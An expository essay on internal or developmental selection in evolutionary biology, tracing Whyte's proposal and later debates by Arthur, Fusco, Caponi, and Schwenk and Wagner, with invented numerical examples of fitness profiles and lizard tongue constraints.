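Whyte did not present the idea as new, and the paper quotes many earlier biologists. T. H. Huxley, Darwin's ally, wrote in 1888 that every species might tend to produce only a limited number of varieties, some of which selection then favoured. In 1919 the American geneticist T. H. Morgan called it thinkable but not probable that genes influenced the direction of their own mutation. Whyte thought this view reasonable given the evidence at the time. He dated the revival of interest in the idea to the 1940s.

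Some of the later authors Whyte credits were concerned with the production of variants, and others with their survival. The geneticist Helen Spurway addressed which variants arise, writing in 1949 that a group of organisms mutates more readily towards some phenotypes than others. She suggested that this "mutation spectrum" might determine how the group can evolve. Haldane took up her ideas, but in 1959 he also considered which variants can develop successfully. He wrote that where mutations interrupt an important process in development, a species' possibilities depend more on its development than on its genes' capacity to mutate.

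Ludwig von Bertalanffy, an Austrian biologist, included both. In 1952 he described evolutionary change as restricted first by the variations possible in the genes, then by those possible in development, and finally by general laws of organisation. The last of these comes closest to Whyte's coordinative conditions. *Ludwig von Bertalanffy's Organismic View on the Theory of Evolution* explains that he also believed internal factors caused organisms to become more highly organised over time, and that usefulness could not explain this trend. Whyte's proposal did not depend on such a trend. Whyte stressed that internal factors left many paths open and worked alongside external ones.

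Antonio Lima-de-Faria, a geneticist at Lund, applied the idea to chromosomes, arguing that their structure was the main influence on their evolution. Whyte thought "main" was too strong. In a January 1961 letter to the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, Lima-de-Faria (1961) complained that Whyte's note in *Science* closely resembled views he himself had published in 1954 and 1956, and that Whyte was unaware of recent work in the field. The 1964 paper quotes Lima-de-Faria at length.

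Whyte found it odd that these ideas had so little effect on general theory. Geneticists had known since the 1930s that many mutations kill embryos. Yet the synthetic theory still assumed, as he put it, that the variations that adaptive selection works on are "adaptively undirected". He believed internal selection contradicted this.

The conflict is milder than he supposed. Imagine that mutations lengthen a bird's beak nine times as often as they shorten it, whether long or short beaks are more useful. The variation is heavily biased, but it isn't directed towards what the bird needs. A defender of the synthetic theory could accept the bias and still say that mutation is adaptively undirected, but would have to give up the belief that selection alone sets the direction of evolution.

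### Two objections and Whyte's replies

Whyte considered the objection that no one can separate the two kinds of selection, because everything in an organism interacts with everything else and past adaptation shaped the developmental process that now filters mutations. He replied that scientists always study some phenomena in isolation, although nothing is completely isolated. A biologist can observe how a particular mutation affects an embryo today, regardless of how that kind of embryo evolved.

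This is a good answer to the point about history, because past selection and present selection are separate causes. It is less helpful for classifying a particular death. Whyte's official test is whether the organism satisfied the coordinative conditions, but nobody knew what they were. As a stopgap, he proposed to separate internal from external selection by stage wherever a protected embryonic phase comes before an exposed one. That is hard to reconcile with his statement that the distinction does not depend on timing. A chick that overheats in the egg dies early from an external cause, and an animal with a badly formed heart valve may die late from an internal one.

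A better test in the book is to follow the mutant in the most favourable environment. If it still fails, the surroundings are probably not to blame. The answer depends on how much help counts as favourable. Some mutant moulds, for example, cannot make a vitamin they need and grow only if a biologist adds it to their food. By this test they satisfy the coordinative conditions, although they clearly have an internal defect.

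Whyte also responded to the complaint that his idea was premature and had no evidence. He argued that biologists already knew of mutations that kill embryos, and that if some mutations fail the test of embryonic survival, others must pass it. He added that genes affect the rates of certain mutations, and that several researchers had explained their observations by internal factors.

The first part of this reply is true, but it proves less than he needed. Elimination gives evolution a direction only if it falls more heavily on some kinds of variant than on others. Suppose that in each of two species, mutations produce 1,000 embryos with longer legs and 1,000 with shorter legs. In the first species, half of each group die, leaving 500 of each. In the second, 900 of the long-legged embryos die but only 100 of the short-legged ones, leaving 100 long-legged and 900 short-legged survivors. A thousand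 embryos die in each species, but only the deaths in the second push evolution in a particular direction, toward shorter legs. Whyte needed figures like these to support his claim, and he had none.

Whyte's point about mutation rates is evidence for biased production, so it supports only part of what he meant by developmental selection. The other researchers' interpretations were suggestive at best. The British embryologist C. H. Waddington, whom Whyte quotes, had called his own examples of selection acting directly on genotypes "not very convincing". Whyte claimed only that the indirect arguments gave "a warning of the possible importance of internal factors".

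Whyte was less cautious when he compared the two theories. Biologists could not go back and measure how fit extinct animals had been, he argued, so "the fittest survive" came close to a tautology. "Well-ordered genotypes survive" would become testable once someone discovered the coordinative conditions. But until then, his own slogan was open to the same criticism. If biologists can tell that an embryo is badly ordered only because it dies, bad order cannot explain its death, whereas they could at least measure fitness in living populations.

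The biologists Lewontin and Caspari raised a different objection in *Developmental Selection of Mutations* (Lewontin, Caspari and Whyte, 1960), an exchange in *Science* two months after the original note. They argued that internal selection was just a form of ordinary natural selection. Whyte's own paper calls developmental selection "a new type of natural selection", but Caponi argues that it is separate from natural selection.

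### Whyte's predictions

In 1964, Whyte wrote that within a generation biologists should be able to produce chosen mutations at known places in the genome and watch some fail and others succeed during development. This prediction turned out well, since by about 1990 geneticists could disable a chosen gene in mice and see whether the embryos survived.

He expected such experiments, and the study of patterns in the sequences of large biological molecules, to help reveal the coordinative conditions. He had particular hopes for the genetic code, which researchers were then deciphering and finished a few years later. A biologist can use the code to work out which protein a gene specifies, but not whether an embryo with an altered version of that protein will develop.

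Whyte's most ambitious prediction was that biologists who knew the conditions and enough about chromosomes might be able to say in advance which class of mutations could survive development in a given species. Biologists can now often predict that a particular mutation will be harmful, because they know what the gene does or because related species rarely vary at that point. They do this case by case, without a general equation of life.

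Nobody seems to have identified the general coordinative conditions Whyte wanted. Doing so would require something like a general theory of how genes and cells interact to build an organism, which biology still lacked when Fusco wrote in 2001. Every organism has to copy its genes and keep its cells supplied with energy, but these requirements are too broad for anyone to work out from them which changes to a limb or a heart an embryo could survive.

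Caponi keeps Whyte's term but expects less of it. Flies and mice share some of the genes that lay out the body, so they may share some constraints. But he thinks vertebrates and insects cannot have exactly the same constraints, and that biologists will have to work them out for each group.

Following Riedl, Riegler bases his version of internal selection on dependencies that build up as a lineage evolves, rather than on universal conditions. New structures develop out of older ones or rely on signals from them, so the older a structure is, the more others tend to depend on it. For example, later structures came to depend on the notochord, which is why, in his account, virtually all the descendants of the animals that first had one still form it. Animals whose ancestors never had a notochord are not restricted in this way.

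## Is internal selection different from ordinary natural selection?

Nobody could apply Whyte's criterion for internal selection without knowing the coordinative conditions. Wallace Arthur, a zoologist who studies how development evolves, later offered a definition that does not depend on them. In *The Origin of Animal Body Plans* (1997), quoted by Fusco, Arthur wrote that internal selection occurs when individuals with different versions of a gene differ in fitness because they differ in internal coordination. He expected these fitness differences to stay about the same across a wide range of environments, whereas differences due to an external agent, such as a predator, would usually depend on the environment.

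*Evolutionary Developmental Biology*, Korthof's (2002) review of Arthur's work, gives the example of a large animal with a small heart. The animal's parts fit together badly wherever it lives.

Arthur defines internal selection more loosely than Whyte did. Whyte described a test that an organism usually passes or fails outright, whereas Arthur compares individuals within a population, so an animal with poor internal coordination may survive but leave fewer offspring than the others.

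### Flat and sloping profiles

Arthur calls the expected pattern a *flat transenvironmental fitness profile*. The profile is a curve that plots fitness against environment. Two examples from a later book by Arthur show the contrast. Some flies have wings that join the thorax badly, so they fly poorly. Others are larger than usual, which helps in dry air because a large body has less surface for its volume. The figures below are invented.

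| | Dry air | Moderate humidity | Humid air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offspring of an ordinary fly | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Offspring of a fly with badly joined wings | 1.6 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| Fitness of badly joined wings relative to ordinary flies | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Offspring of a larger fly | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Fitness of larger flies relative to ordinary flies | 1.5 | 1 | 0.75 |

For the badly winged flies, the ratio is constant while the gap ranges from 0.4 to 1.2 offspring. The ratio is better to plot because it determines how the make-up of the population changes. If badly winged flies start as half of a population and their offspring resemble them, they will be 44% of the next generation in both dry and humid air, even though far more flies of both kinds survive in humid air.

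Badly joined wings therefore give a horizontal line at 0.8. Larger bodies give a line that falls from 1.5 to 0.75 and passes through 1 at moderate humidity. Where a line crosses 1, selection changes direction, so a change of climate can make an advantageous variant disadvantageous. A line can also slope without crossing 1. If a variant's relative fitness were 0.9 in dry air and 0.6 in humid air, it would disappear in both, but faster in humid air.

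Arthur defines internal selection by its cause, poor coordination, which should produce a flat profile. The two do not always occur together. Mutant moulds that depend on an added vitamin, for example, have a steep profile although their defect is internal. Conversely, Fusco gives the example of a mutation that lowers fertility by the same amount in every environment. Its profile is flat, but this alone does not show whether poor coordination is the cause.

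### From a sharp division to a continuum

In 1997, Arthur argued that internal and external selection were entirely separate, with no continuum between them, because a selective agent either is part of the organism or is not. He had changed his mind by 2004, when, as Caponi reports, he wrote in *Biased Embryos and Evolution* that purely internal and purely external selection probably do not exist, and that if they do, they are only the two ends of a spectrum.

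Arthur used the badly winged fly as an example of a case very near the internal end. Flight takes place in an environment, but he pointed out that flying well is an advantage in every forest and meadow, so no particular feature of the surroundings accounts for the difference in fitness. He therefore described the difference as independent, or almost independent, of the environment, and treated the removal of such flies as the internal selection that Whyte had in mind.

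Whether a cause lies inside an organism sounds like a yes-or-no question, but how much a variant's relative fitness changes from place to place is a matter of degree, so anyone who defines internal selection by this profile should expect intermediate cases. Even the large animal with the small heart is probably one. It might live for years in an enclosure with regular meals, but collapse in open country the first time a predator chased it. Its relative fitness would then depend on its environment, although the fault is in its own proportions.

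So the 2004 view fits the profile better than the 1997 view did. But it requires someone to decide how flat a profile must be before the selection counts as internal, and which environments the profile should cover.

### Two genes that have to match

Fusco describes a simple case in which coordination depends only on genes. An organism has one copy of each gene. One gene has versions X and x. The rest of the genome can be treated as a second gene, with versions Y and y. The product of X works best with Y, and that of x with y. Fusco gives no numbers, so we will assume that matched pairs have a fitness of 1 and mismatched pairs 0.8.

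| | With Y | With y |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 0.8 |
| x | 0.8 | 1 |

Neither X nor x is better in itself. Let *q* be the share of organisms that carry Y, and suppose that sexual reproduction combines the two genes at random. An organism with X then has a matching partner gene with probability *q*, and an organism with x has one with probability 1 − *q*. Their average fitnesses are:

X: *q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × 0.8 = 0.8 + 0.2*q*

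x: *q* × 0.8 + (1 − *q*) × 1 = 1 − 0.2*q*

X has a higher average than x whenever *q* is above one half. If 70% of organisms carry Y, those with X average 0.94 and those with x average 0.86. If X also starts at 70%, it rises to about 71.8% in one generation. Y rises by the same amount, because the calculation is the same with X and Y exchanged, and the population moves towards XY. If X and Y both start at 30%, both become rarer and the population moves towards xy.

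None of this depends on the surroundings, as long as they affect all four combinations equally. If a drought halves the fitness of every organism, the averages become 0.47 and 0.43, and X spreads as fast as before. In Arthur's terms, the profile across environments is flat. Selection can still favour different genes in identical surroundings, so two populations could evolve towards opposite pairs if different genes were common in each at the start.

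Each population would seem healthy until it interbred with the other. If the two genes are inherited independently, half the offspring of an XY parent and an xy parent will be mismatched, and the offspring's average fitness will be 0.9.

Fusco says that this is internal selection for a biologist who tracks the gene X, because X's success depends on the genes it is combined with. A biologist who tracks whole organisms can say more simply that natural selection favours XY and xy over the other two combinations. Whyte had already remarked that an organism is a highly organised "environment" for its own genes. Whether selection counts as internal therefore depends on whether a gene or an organism is being selected, and Arthur's 1997 division between agents inside and outside the organism does not settle which to choose.

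### A new name for an old process?

The oldest objection to internal selection is that it may be only a new name for *normalising selection*, the routine removal of harmful mutations from a population. According to Caponi, Lewontin and Caspari suggested this in a 1960 exchange. Geneticists had by then studied normalising selection for decades.

They were right about the frequencies of variants. Suppose one mutation lowers fitness by 20% because it deforms a heart valve, and another lowers it by 20% because it makes the animal easier for hawks to see. After ten generations, each will have fallen to about 11% of its original frequency relative to the normal version (0.8 to the tenth power). Arthur accepted in 1997 that population genetics models do not distinguish internal from external agents.

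Whyte thought that eliminating harmful mutations and preserving successful ones were separate processes, as different as death and continued reproduction, and that geneticists had studied the first and neglected the second. The argument is weak as a claim about frequencies, because when embryos with a harmful mutation die, the remaining variants make up a larger share of the population. The distinction is more useful for explanation, since a biologist could know many ways for a limb to go wrong and still not know which new kinds of limb would work.

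Caponi replies differently, by reserving "internal selection" for variants that would fail in any environment. On his account, normalising selection removes variants that fail where the population lives but might do well elsewhere. But he also quotes the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky, who describes normalising selection as removing *unconditionally* harmful variants. Variants that fail in every environment are unconditionally harmful, so by Dobzhansky's description normalising selection removes them too.

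Cases that share a name can behave differently later, which the relabelling objection does not account for. If the hawks leave, the conspicuous animals may stop disappearing, but the animals with deformed valves will continue to disappear for as long as they depend on those valves.

### What does the selecting?

Fusco objects to the word "internal" because it suggests that something inside the organism does the selecting, which he thinks leads to circular reasoning.

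He begins with two ways selection can happen. One is like sieving sand, where the width of the mesh determines in advance which grains will pass, so the sieve both supplies the criterion and applies it. The other is competition among processes. For instance, several chemical reactions may depend on the same catalyst, and one may come to dominate because its ingredients bind to the catalyst more readily or its products last longer. No part of the apparatus contains a rule about which reaction should win. An observer can work one out afterwards, but it only describes the result.

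In his view, natural selection mostly works in the second way. Fitness measures success after the event and is not a rule applied in advance. A selective agent, such as a predator or a cold winter, sets the conditions under which organisms survive and reproduce.

Poor coordination, by contrast, is a feature of the organisms themselves, and one reason some of them do badly under those conditions. Calling it the agent of selection as well treats the same feature as both what selection acts on and what does the selecting. Fusco compares this to saying that the peppered moth's colour is the agent that selects its colour. He would class coordination with performance measures such as resting metabolic rate, which depend on the way many structures work together.

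Fusco argues that an embryo whose heart never forms still has to sustain itself in a physical world, even if no external agent seems to cause its failure. Organisms need energy and materials from outside, and they live for only a limited time, so a lineage continues only if they reproduce. A failure that occurs in every environment is still a failure to obtain these resources and reproduce.

The argument rules out an internal agent, and so removes Arthur's 1997 reason for a sharp division. It does not affect the flat profile, because a profile shows only what happens to fitness, wherever the agent is, so Fusco can still use the term "internal selection". Arthur commented on drafts of Fusco's paper, which came out three years before *Biased Embryos and Evolution*, and the argument may have helped to change his mind.

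In 2003, Günter Wagner and Kurt Schwenk, whose theory of stable sets of traits builds on internal selection, similarly treated internal and external selection as two components of natural selection. Caponi reports that they see the external component as changing with the environment and the internal one as essentially constant, because the organism carries it wherever it goes.

### Fitness without comparison

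Caponi thinks Wagner and Schwenk make a category mistake. An embryo that dies because its development breaks down has not lost a competition, and he holds that the notion of fitness does not apply to it.

Caponi's argument depends on fitness, in his sense, being a variant's reproductive success relative to that of its rivals in the population. If the rivals begin to do worse, the variant's fitness rises even if the variant itself hasn't changed. A lethal variant can't benefit in this way, because a dead embryo leaves no offspring however badly the others do. A biologist can discover this by watching that one embryo. Caponi allows that one could speak of zero fitness here, but points out that one can arrive at the zero without knowing anything about the other variants. He concludes that internal selection neither produces nor requires differences in fitness, and so is not a kind of natural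 selection.

The biologist Gerhard Schlosser had taken the opposite view in 2007. He held that the theory of natural selection always presupposes variants that differ in fitness, and that "internal selection" is shorthand for selection among variants whose fitness differs mainly because of constraints inside the organism. Caponi agrees that natural selection presupposes differences in fitness but denies that internal selection does.

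Population geneticists routinely give lethal variants a fitness of zero, and their equations work with that value. For example, a version of a gene might kill every embryo with two copies of it and do no harm to embryos with one. If that version makes up 10% of the copies of the gene in the population and mating is random, 1,000 embryos will on average include 810 with no copy of the lethal version, 180 with one and 10 with two. The ten die, and the other 990 have 1,980 copies of the gene, of which 180 are the lethal version, so its frequency has fallen from 10% to 9.1%.

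Watching one of the ten embryos would show why it died. To know that the frequency had fallen to 9.1%, one has to compare it with the other embryos, because the frequency depends on how many others there were and what they carried.

A fitness of zero is also the same kind of quantity as any other fitness. Ramsey and Villegas (2024), in *Developmental Channeling and Evolutionary Dappling*, follow a common philosophical account on which fitness belongs to an individual organism and is the number of descendants it can be expected to leave, averaged over the different lives it might lead. An organism that is equally likely to have one offspring or two has a fitness of 1.5, and an embryo that is certain to die has a fitness of zero in the same sense. Neither value requires a comparison with rivals. Comparison matters at the level of the population, because fitness leads to adaptation only where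 individuals differ in it and the differences are heritable.

Caponi's point about rivals is true, but it follows from arithmetic. Relative fitness is a variant's fitness divided by its rivals' fitness, so a variant with zero fitness has zero relative fitness against any rivals whose fitness is positive. But if a variant has a fitness of 0.01 and its rivals have 1, halving the rivals' fitness doubles the variant's relative fitness from 0.01 to 0.02.

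A sharp boundary at zero could also, oddly, place mutations with nearly the same effect under different forces. Imagine two mutations, each carried by 100 embryos. The first kills all of them, and the second kills 99 and leaves one that survives to breed. Caponi counts a course of development as sound if it can reach reproduction somewhere, so the second mutation would seem to be under natural selection and the first under a different force, even though 99 of the deaths in each group have the same cause.

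He applies the same reasoning to a mutation that makes a buffalo larger and stronger than the rest of its herd but sterile. He says the animal can never enter into Darwinian competition with the smaller ones because it never reaches reproductive maturity. But it can still affect how well they do, because it eats grass that they need and may push them away from water.

Caponi does identify something that the word "selection" tends to obscure, which is that an embryo's development can break down whether or not there are healthy embryos nearby. If every embryo in a population had the same lethal defect, each would fail on its own account, as he says, and the population would die out. There would be no selection, because there would be no other type to survive. A breakdown in development can explain why an embryo's fitness is zero, but it becomes selection only when other embryos survive, as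 Schlosser's formulation requires.

### The fly in the cave

Caponi also disputes Arthur's example of a fly with badly joined wings, in which Arthur assumed that good flight is always an advantage. Caponi imagines a very dry region full of small, dark, humid caves where flies leave their larvae. A fly that flies well may leave the cave and dry out, while one with badly joined wings stays underground and might do better. He adds that moles descend from a shrew-like animal, though it is hard to imagine such an animal managing without good eyesight.

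Riegler mentions cavefish and certain newts with reduced eyes. They show that a population can survive the loss of an organ that seems indispensable. They do not by themselves show that the loss was an advantage, since an organ that no longer matters may also decay as mutations accumulate. The cave-fly explanation, however, works only if the bad wings are useful.

If they are, the profile of the badly joined wings is no longer flat. It might be 0.8 in every forest and meadow but 1.1 in the cave, so selection would favour these wings in the cave and remove them elsewhere.

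In a less exotic version of Caponi's example, predators become scarcer and food more plentiful, and badly winged flies might become more common without ever outnumbering normal ones. A standard calculation shows how. Suppose that in each generation mutation turns one fly in 100,000 into a badly winged one, and selection removes a fraction *s* of the badly winged flies already present. Their frequency settles where the additions equal the removals, at 1/100,000 divided by *s*. If their relative fitness is 0.8, *s* is 0.2, and about one fly in 20,000 has bad wings. If an easier life raises their relative fitness to 0.95, *s* falls to 0.05, and the frequency rises to one in 5,000.

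Caponi concludes that ordinary natural selection had been keeping the badly winged flies rare. The example shows that their disadvantage depends partly on predators and food. It is weaker evidence against Arthur's claim that fitness differences stay *approximately* constant across a *wide* range of environments. One strange cave is compatible with that claim, and Caponi concedes that such a cave may never exist. A fourfold change in frequency when predators become scarce is a more serious problem for Arthur's claim, because predator numbers vary in ordinary forests and meadows.

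Arthur wants internal selection to include mild faults of coordination, and he accepts that the category's boundaries will be vague. Caponi wants a category with no exceptions, so he admits only variants that could not complete a life cycle in any possible environment. These are embryos that cannot live and animals that can never breed. He acknowledges that this criterion can't be tested directly, because there are infinitely many possible environments.

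Instead, he relies on studying how the organism is built. If a biologist can see that a course of development contradicts itself, so to speak, there is no need to look for an environment that would rescue it. His example is a human embryo with anencephaly, in which much of the brain and skull is missing. Medical technology does not count as an environment, so a body that could survive only with an artificial heart or a transplant still fails. But a chick that could grow up only in an artificial shelter passes, even if it would die within hours of hatching in the wild. The idea seems to be that a shelter changes the surroundings, whereas a transplant finishes building the animal. This distinction is reasonable for those two cases but harder to apply to a drug that replaces a missing hormone, because the drug comes from outside the body, like food, but does the work of an organ.

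### What an experiment could settle

Much of the disagreement is about what to call the process. Suppose 100 of 1,000 embryos carry a mutation that stops the heart from forming, and no embryo dies of anything else. Fusco would call the 100 deaths natural selection for internal coordination. Wagner and Schwenk would assign them to the internal component of natural selection, and Caponi would say they were not natural selection at all. All of them would still expect 900 survivors.

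Arthur's claim about profiles is different, because measurements could contradict it. A biologist can raise flies with and without a mutation in several environments and compare how many offspring they leave. If the mutation halves the number of offspring in cool, damp cages and makes no difference in warm, dry ones, its profile is not flat, even if the flies' anatomy led the biologist to expect a flat one.

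In the two-gene case, the biologist can run a further test by changing the genetic background as well as the environment. The table compares X and x with another pair of versions, Z and z, whose effects depend only on humidity. It gives the fitness of X divided by that of x, and the fitness of Z divided by that of z. The ratios for Z and z are again invented.

| | Humid, with Y | Dry, with Y | Humid, with y | Dry, with y |
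|---|---|---|---|---|
| X compared with x | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Z compared with z | 1.25 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.8 |

Changing the humidity reverses selection on Z without affecting selection on X, and changing the partner gene reverses selection on X without affecting selection on Z. Selection on real genes may depend on both, in which case the experiment measures how much each contributes. This gives Arthur's continuum a definite meaning without our having to decide whether the agent of selection is inside the fly.

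It would still not show that coordination was the cause. A gene might suit one genetic background because its product has to fit with those of other genes in the embryo, or because together they give the adult a colour that every local predator overlooks. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to follow the flies' development to find out what goes wrong in the mismatched ones.

It is also hard to establish that a profile is flat. With 100 flies of each kind and survival of around 80%, chance alone typically shifts the difference between the two survival rates by about six percentage points, so a real difference of four points could easily go unnoticed. Selection of that strength would matter a great deal over a hundred generations. The cages may also all be small, with food within walking distance, in which case flies with badly joined wings may do as well as the others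 at every temperature and humidity. The profile will then be flat at 1, although the same flies would be at a disadvantage in any forest.

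## How do Schwenk and Wagner explain traits that stay the same while environments change?

Kurt Schwenk, who studies how reptiles feed, and Günter Wagner, an evolutionary biologist, wanted to explain traits that stay much the same for millions of years. Their main example is the tongue of the iguanians, a group of lizards that includes iguanas, agamas and chameleons. Iguanians live in deserts and rainforests, on the ground and in trees, and as a group they eat almost everything that lizards eat. Yet they all grab small prey with their tongues, and the body parts they use to do it vary little. Chameleons, which shoot the tongue out much further than the rest, are a conspicuous exception. *On the Evolutionary Significance of Developmental Constraints* (Menser, 2003), a philosophy dissertation that discusses the theory at length, reports Schwenk and Wagner's conclusion that no particular environment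 could account for this uniformity.

Schwenk and Wagner looked for the cause of the trait's stability in the rest of the lizard's body. They presented their theory in *Evolutionarily Stable Configurations* (2000) and a second paper a year later, then wrote two chapters on what biologists should mean by "constraint".

### Traits that work as a set

Schwenk and Wagner (2001), in *Function and the Evolution of Phenotypic Stability*, define an *evolutionarily stable configuration* as a system of interacting traits in which each trait is "judged" by its contribution to what the whole system does. They call this part of selection internal because it "travels with the organism wherever it goes". A lizard that moves from a forest to a desert leaves its old predators behind, but its tongue still has to work with the same jaw muscles.

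Feeding shows why a part's contribution to the whole matters. Menser lists five stages: subduing the prey, taking it into the mouth, processing it, moving it back through the mouth and swallowing it. If a lizard succeeds at each stage 90% of the time, it swallows about 59% of the prey it attacks (0.9 to the fifth power). If a mutation halves its success at one stage, that share falls to about 30%, and even perfect performance at the other four stages would raise it only to 45%.

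Each configuration also has a *proper function*, the philosopher Ruth Millikan's term for the past usefulness that explains why a system exists. The iguanian system's proper function is to grasp small food items with the tongue. The tongue holds prey with glue-like mucus and the friction of its rough surface. Without that grip, the rest of the system can't perform this function.

Menser reports that Wagner and Schwenk (2000) defined internal selection by two conditions. The ranking of variants by fitness must stay the same across a range of environments, and it must depend on which traits occur together. The invented numbers of surviving offspring below meet both conditions.

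| Tongue and tongue muscles | Desert | Forest |
|---|---|---|
| Broad tongue, strong muscles | 5 | 10 |
| Narrow tongue, strong muscles | 2 | 6 |
| Narrow tongue, weak muscles | 1.5 | 4 |
| Broad tongue, weak muscles | 1 | 3 |

The tongues rank in the same order in both places, but that order depends on the muscles. A broad tongue is better than a narrow one if the muscles are strong, and worse if they are weak.

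This condition is easier to satisfy than Arthur's flat profile. Among lizards with strong muscles, the narrow tongue has 40% of the broad one's fitness in the desert and 60% in the forest, so its profile slopes, but selection removes narrow tongues in both places, only faster in the desert. Arthur's flies with badly joined wings also remain less fit than normal flies when predators are scarce. Only Caponi's imaginary cave changes which variant is fitter. Selection in a consistent direction is enough to explain why a trait stays the same, so the weaker condition seems better for Schwenk and Wagner's purpose.

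### How one trait can hold the others still

A set of matched traits could still evolve if they all changed together in small steps, as in Whyte's circle of solutions. Schwenk and Wagner propose that a *functional trade-off* keeps the set from changing. In such a trade-off, one trait serves two functions but can be at its best for only one of them.

The front of a lizard's tongue also picks up chemicals and carries them to the vomeronasal organ, a sense organ above the roof of the mouth that detects the trails of prey and the presence and sex of other lizards. A thin, narrow tongue that flicks quickly is best for this but bad at holding a beetle. Menser reports that iguanians have only a limited chemical sense and rely more on sight.

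A *keystone character* is a trait whose involvement in a trade-off can stabilise a whole system because other traits depend on it, directly or through one another. In the lizard, the front of the tongue is the obvious candidate, and the dependencies might run like this:

1. The lizard must catch food, so the front of the tongue stays broad and sticky.
2. A broad tongue is heavy, so the muscles that push it out and pull it back have to be strong.
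3. These muscles pull on the bones and cartilage of the throat, which have to withstand the force.
4. The mouth has to open early and wide enough for the tongue to pass.

Now suppose that food becomes scarce and weaker muscles would save energy. In a lizard with a narrow tongue, a mutation that weakened the muscles might be an improvement. In an iguanian it loses prey. The muscles stay strong although only the tongue is caught in the trade-off, and the throat skeleton stays sturdy because the muscles are strong. (Riedl's idea of burden also rests on accumulated dependencies.)

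If this is right, another structure has to take over the function before such a system can evolve freely, and a change of climate is not usually what frees it. Wagner and Schwenk thought this had happened once in lizards, when one lineage began to seize prey with its jaws. The tongue no longer had to be sticky and could become a better chemical sensor. Menser adds that Wagner and Schwenk found no change in diet or habitat associated with the switch.

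### Constraint for one trait and selection for another

It isn't obvious that a tongue that selection keeps unchanged should count as constrained, and in 1995 Schwenk would have said it shouldn't. According to Menser, he then divided constraints into two classes. One consisted of patterns in the history of life, such as the persistence of some 35 animal body plans, whatever their cause. The other consisted of processes that make development produce variants unevenly, and Schwenk excluded natural selection from this class. In the 2001 paper, however, internal selection limits how far a trait responds to the environment, which is what people usually mean by a constraint.

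The two later chapters, "Constraint", in *Keywords and concepts in evolutionary developmental biology* (2003), and *The relativism of constraints on phenotypic evolution* (2004), deal with this by making the term "constraint" relative. On this view, to say that something is constrained, one has to name the trait, say how it would be expected to evolve without the constraint, and specify the level of organisation and the period of time.

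In a population of iguanians whose prey hides under leaves, a variant with a narrower tongue might find 20% more prey by smell but lose its grip so often that it swallows only 60% of the usual share of what it finds. It would get 72% of the normal amount of food (1.2 × 0.6) and leave fewer offspring.

| Trait in question | Expected evolution | What the loss of narrow-tongued lizards does | Name for it |
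|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to smell prey | Improves, because finding more prey is useful | Prevents the improvement | Constraint |
| Grip on prey | Stays good, because losing prey is costly | Keeps the grip good | Selection |

The same lizards go hungry in both rows. Their failure to feed is a constraint to someone studying smell and ordinary selection to someone studying grip.

The level matters because the constraint disappears at the level of the whole animal, where selection favours the lizard that gets more food. The period matters too. Schwenk wrote in 1995 that few traits can be called constrained over a long enough time, since most functional systems are redesigned repeatedly. A tongue might be constrained over 10,000 generations but not over 100 million years. The stage of life also matters because, as Fusco points out, selection among embryos limits the variants available among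 adults.

This is a sensible rule for using the word, and it removes the apparent conflict with Schwenk's earlier view. But Schwenk and Wagner's term covers both generative and selective constraints, so anyone who uses it still has to find out whether a missing variant was ever produced. The narrow-tongued lizards in the example hatched and then did badly, but the ability to smell would have been constrained in their sense even if no such lizard had ever hatched.

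### Van Dooren's formula

Van Dooren (2011), in *Evolutionary Constraints*, a set of lecture slides, gave the theory a mathematical form. Selection acts on a gene only through what the gene does to the phenotype, so its strength is a product:

selection on a gene = effect of the gene on the phenotype × effect of the phenotype on fitness

This is the chain rule of calculus. Van Dooren also includes a factor of one half, because a new mutation usually occurs in only one of an animal's two copies of a gene. The first factor depends on development and the second on ecology. In an evolutionarily stable configuration, the first factor is zero for every gene involved. The product is then zero whatever the second factor is, so a change of environment cannot change these genes.

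The slides use a lizard's tongue as the example. The relevant phenotype is the rate at which the lizard captures prey. A plot of this rate against the form of the tongue is hump-shaped, and the population sits at the top, where the slope is zero.

Suppose the capture rate is 0.8 − 0.05(*x* − 6)², where *x* is the width of the tongue in millimetres. The rate peaks at 80% when the tongue is 6 mm wide. Suppose also that fitness is ten times the capture rate in a desert, where insects are scarce, and twice the capture rate in a forest, where they are plentiful.

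| Tongue width | Capture rate | Slope of capture rate | Selection on width in the desert | Selection on width in the forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 75% | +0.1 | +1 | +0.2 |
| 6 mm | 80% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 mm | 75% | −0.1 | −1 | −0.2 |

A positive number means selection favours wider tongues. Selection returns the width to 6 mm in both places, five times as strongly in the desert.

The formula alone can't show whether this limit is generative or selective, because its first factor combines the gene's effect on tongue width with the width's effect on the capture rate. The product is zero if either effect is zero. If development is so well buffered that mutations no longer alter the width, every lizard has a 6 mm tongue and the limit is generative. If mutations do alter the width but the population is at the peak, lizards with 5 mm and 7 mm tongues hatch but catch less, so the limit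 is selective. The difference appears only with larger changes. In the second case, a change of a whole millimetre lowers the capture rate by 5 percentage points, while in the first case no mutation produces such a change.

Schwenk and Wagner's account describes the second case, in which the limit on width is selective. The limit on the capture rate itself, however, is generative, because no width lets a lizard catch 90% of its prey, and so no mutation that alters only the width can produce a lizard that does.

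Van Dooren makes the general point that the explanation can shift between variation and selection depending on which trait is measured. He relates this to the breeder's equation, *R* = *G*β, where *R* is the evolutionary response, *G* the heritable variation and β the strength and direction of selection. The response is zero if either *G* or β is zero. A biologist who measured tongue width at the top of the hump would find plenty of variation but no selection for wider or narrower tongues (β = 0). A colleague who measured capture rate in the same lizards would find strong selection for a higher rate but almost no heritable variation that selection could use (*G* close to zero), because small changes in width barely affect the rate.

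One of the formula's two strong assumptions is that the hump is in the same place everywhere. If a 7 mm tongue is best for large beetles and a 6 mm one for ants, then a change of prey shifts the hump, the first factor is no longer zero, and the environment does affect the genes. So the formula gives the conditions under which the tongue would be independent of the environment, but it doesn't explain why it should be.

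The other assumption is that the tongue affects fitness only through the capture rate. This leaves out smell, and therefore the trade-off between smell and capture. Suppose each millimetre of narrowing adds 0.2 to fitness by improving the lizard's sense of smell. At 6 mm, selection through capture is zero but selection through smell is not, so the tongue narrows until the two effects balance. With the figures above, this happens at 5.8 mm in the desert and 5 mm in the forest, so the compromise does change with the environment.

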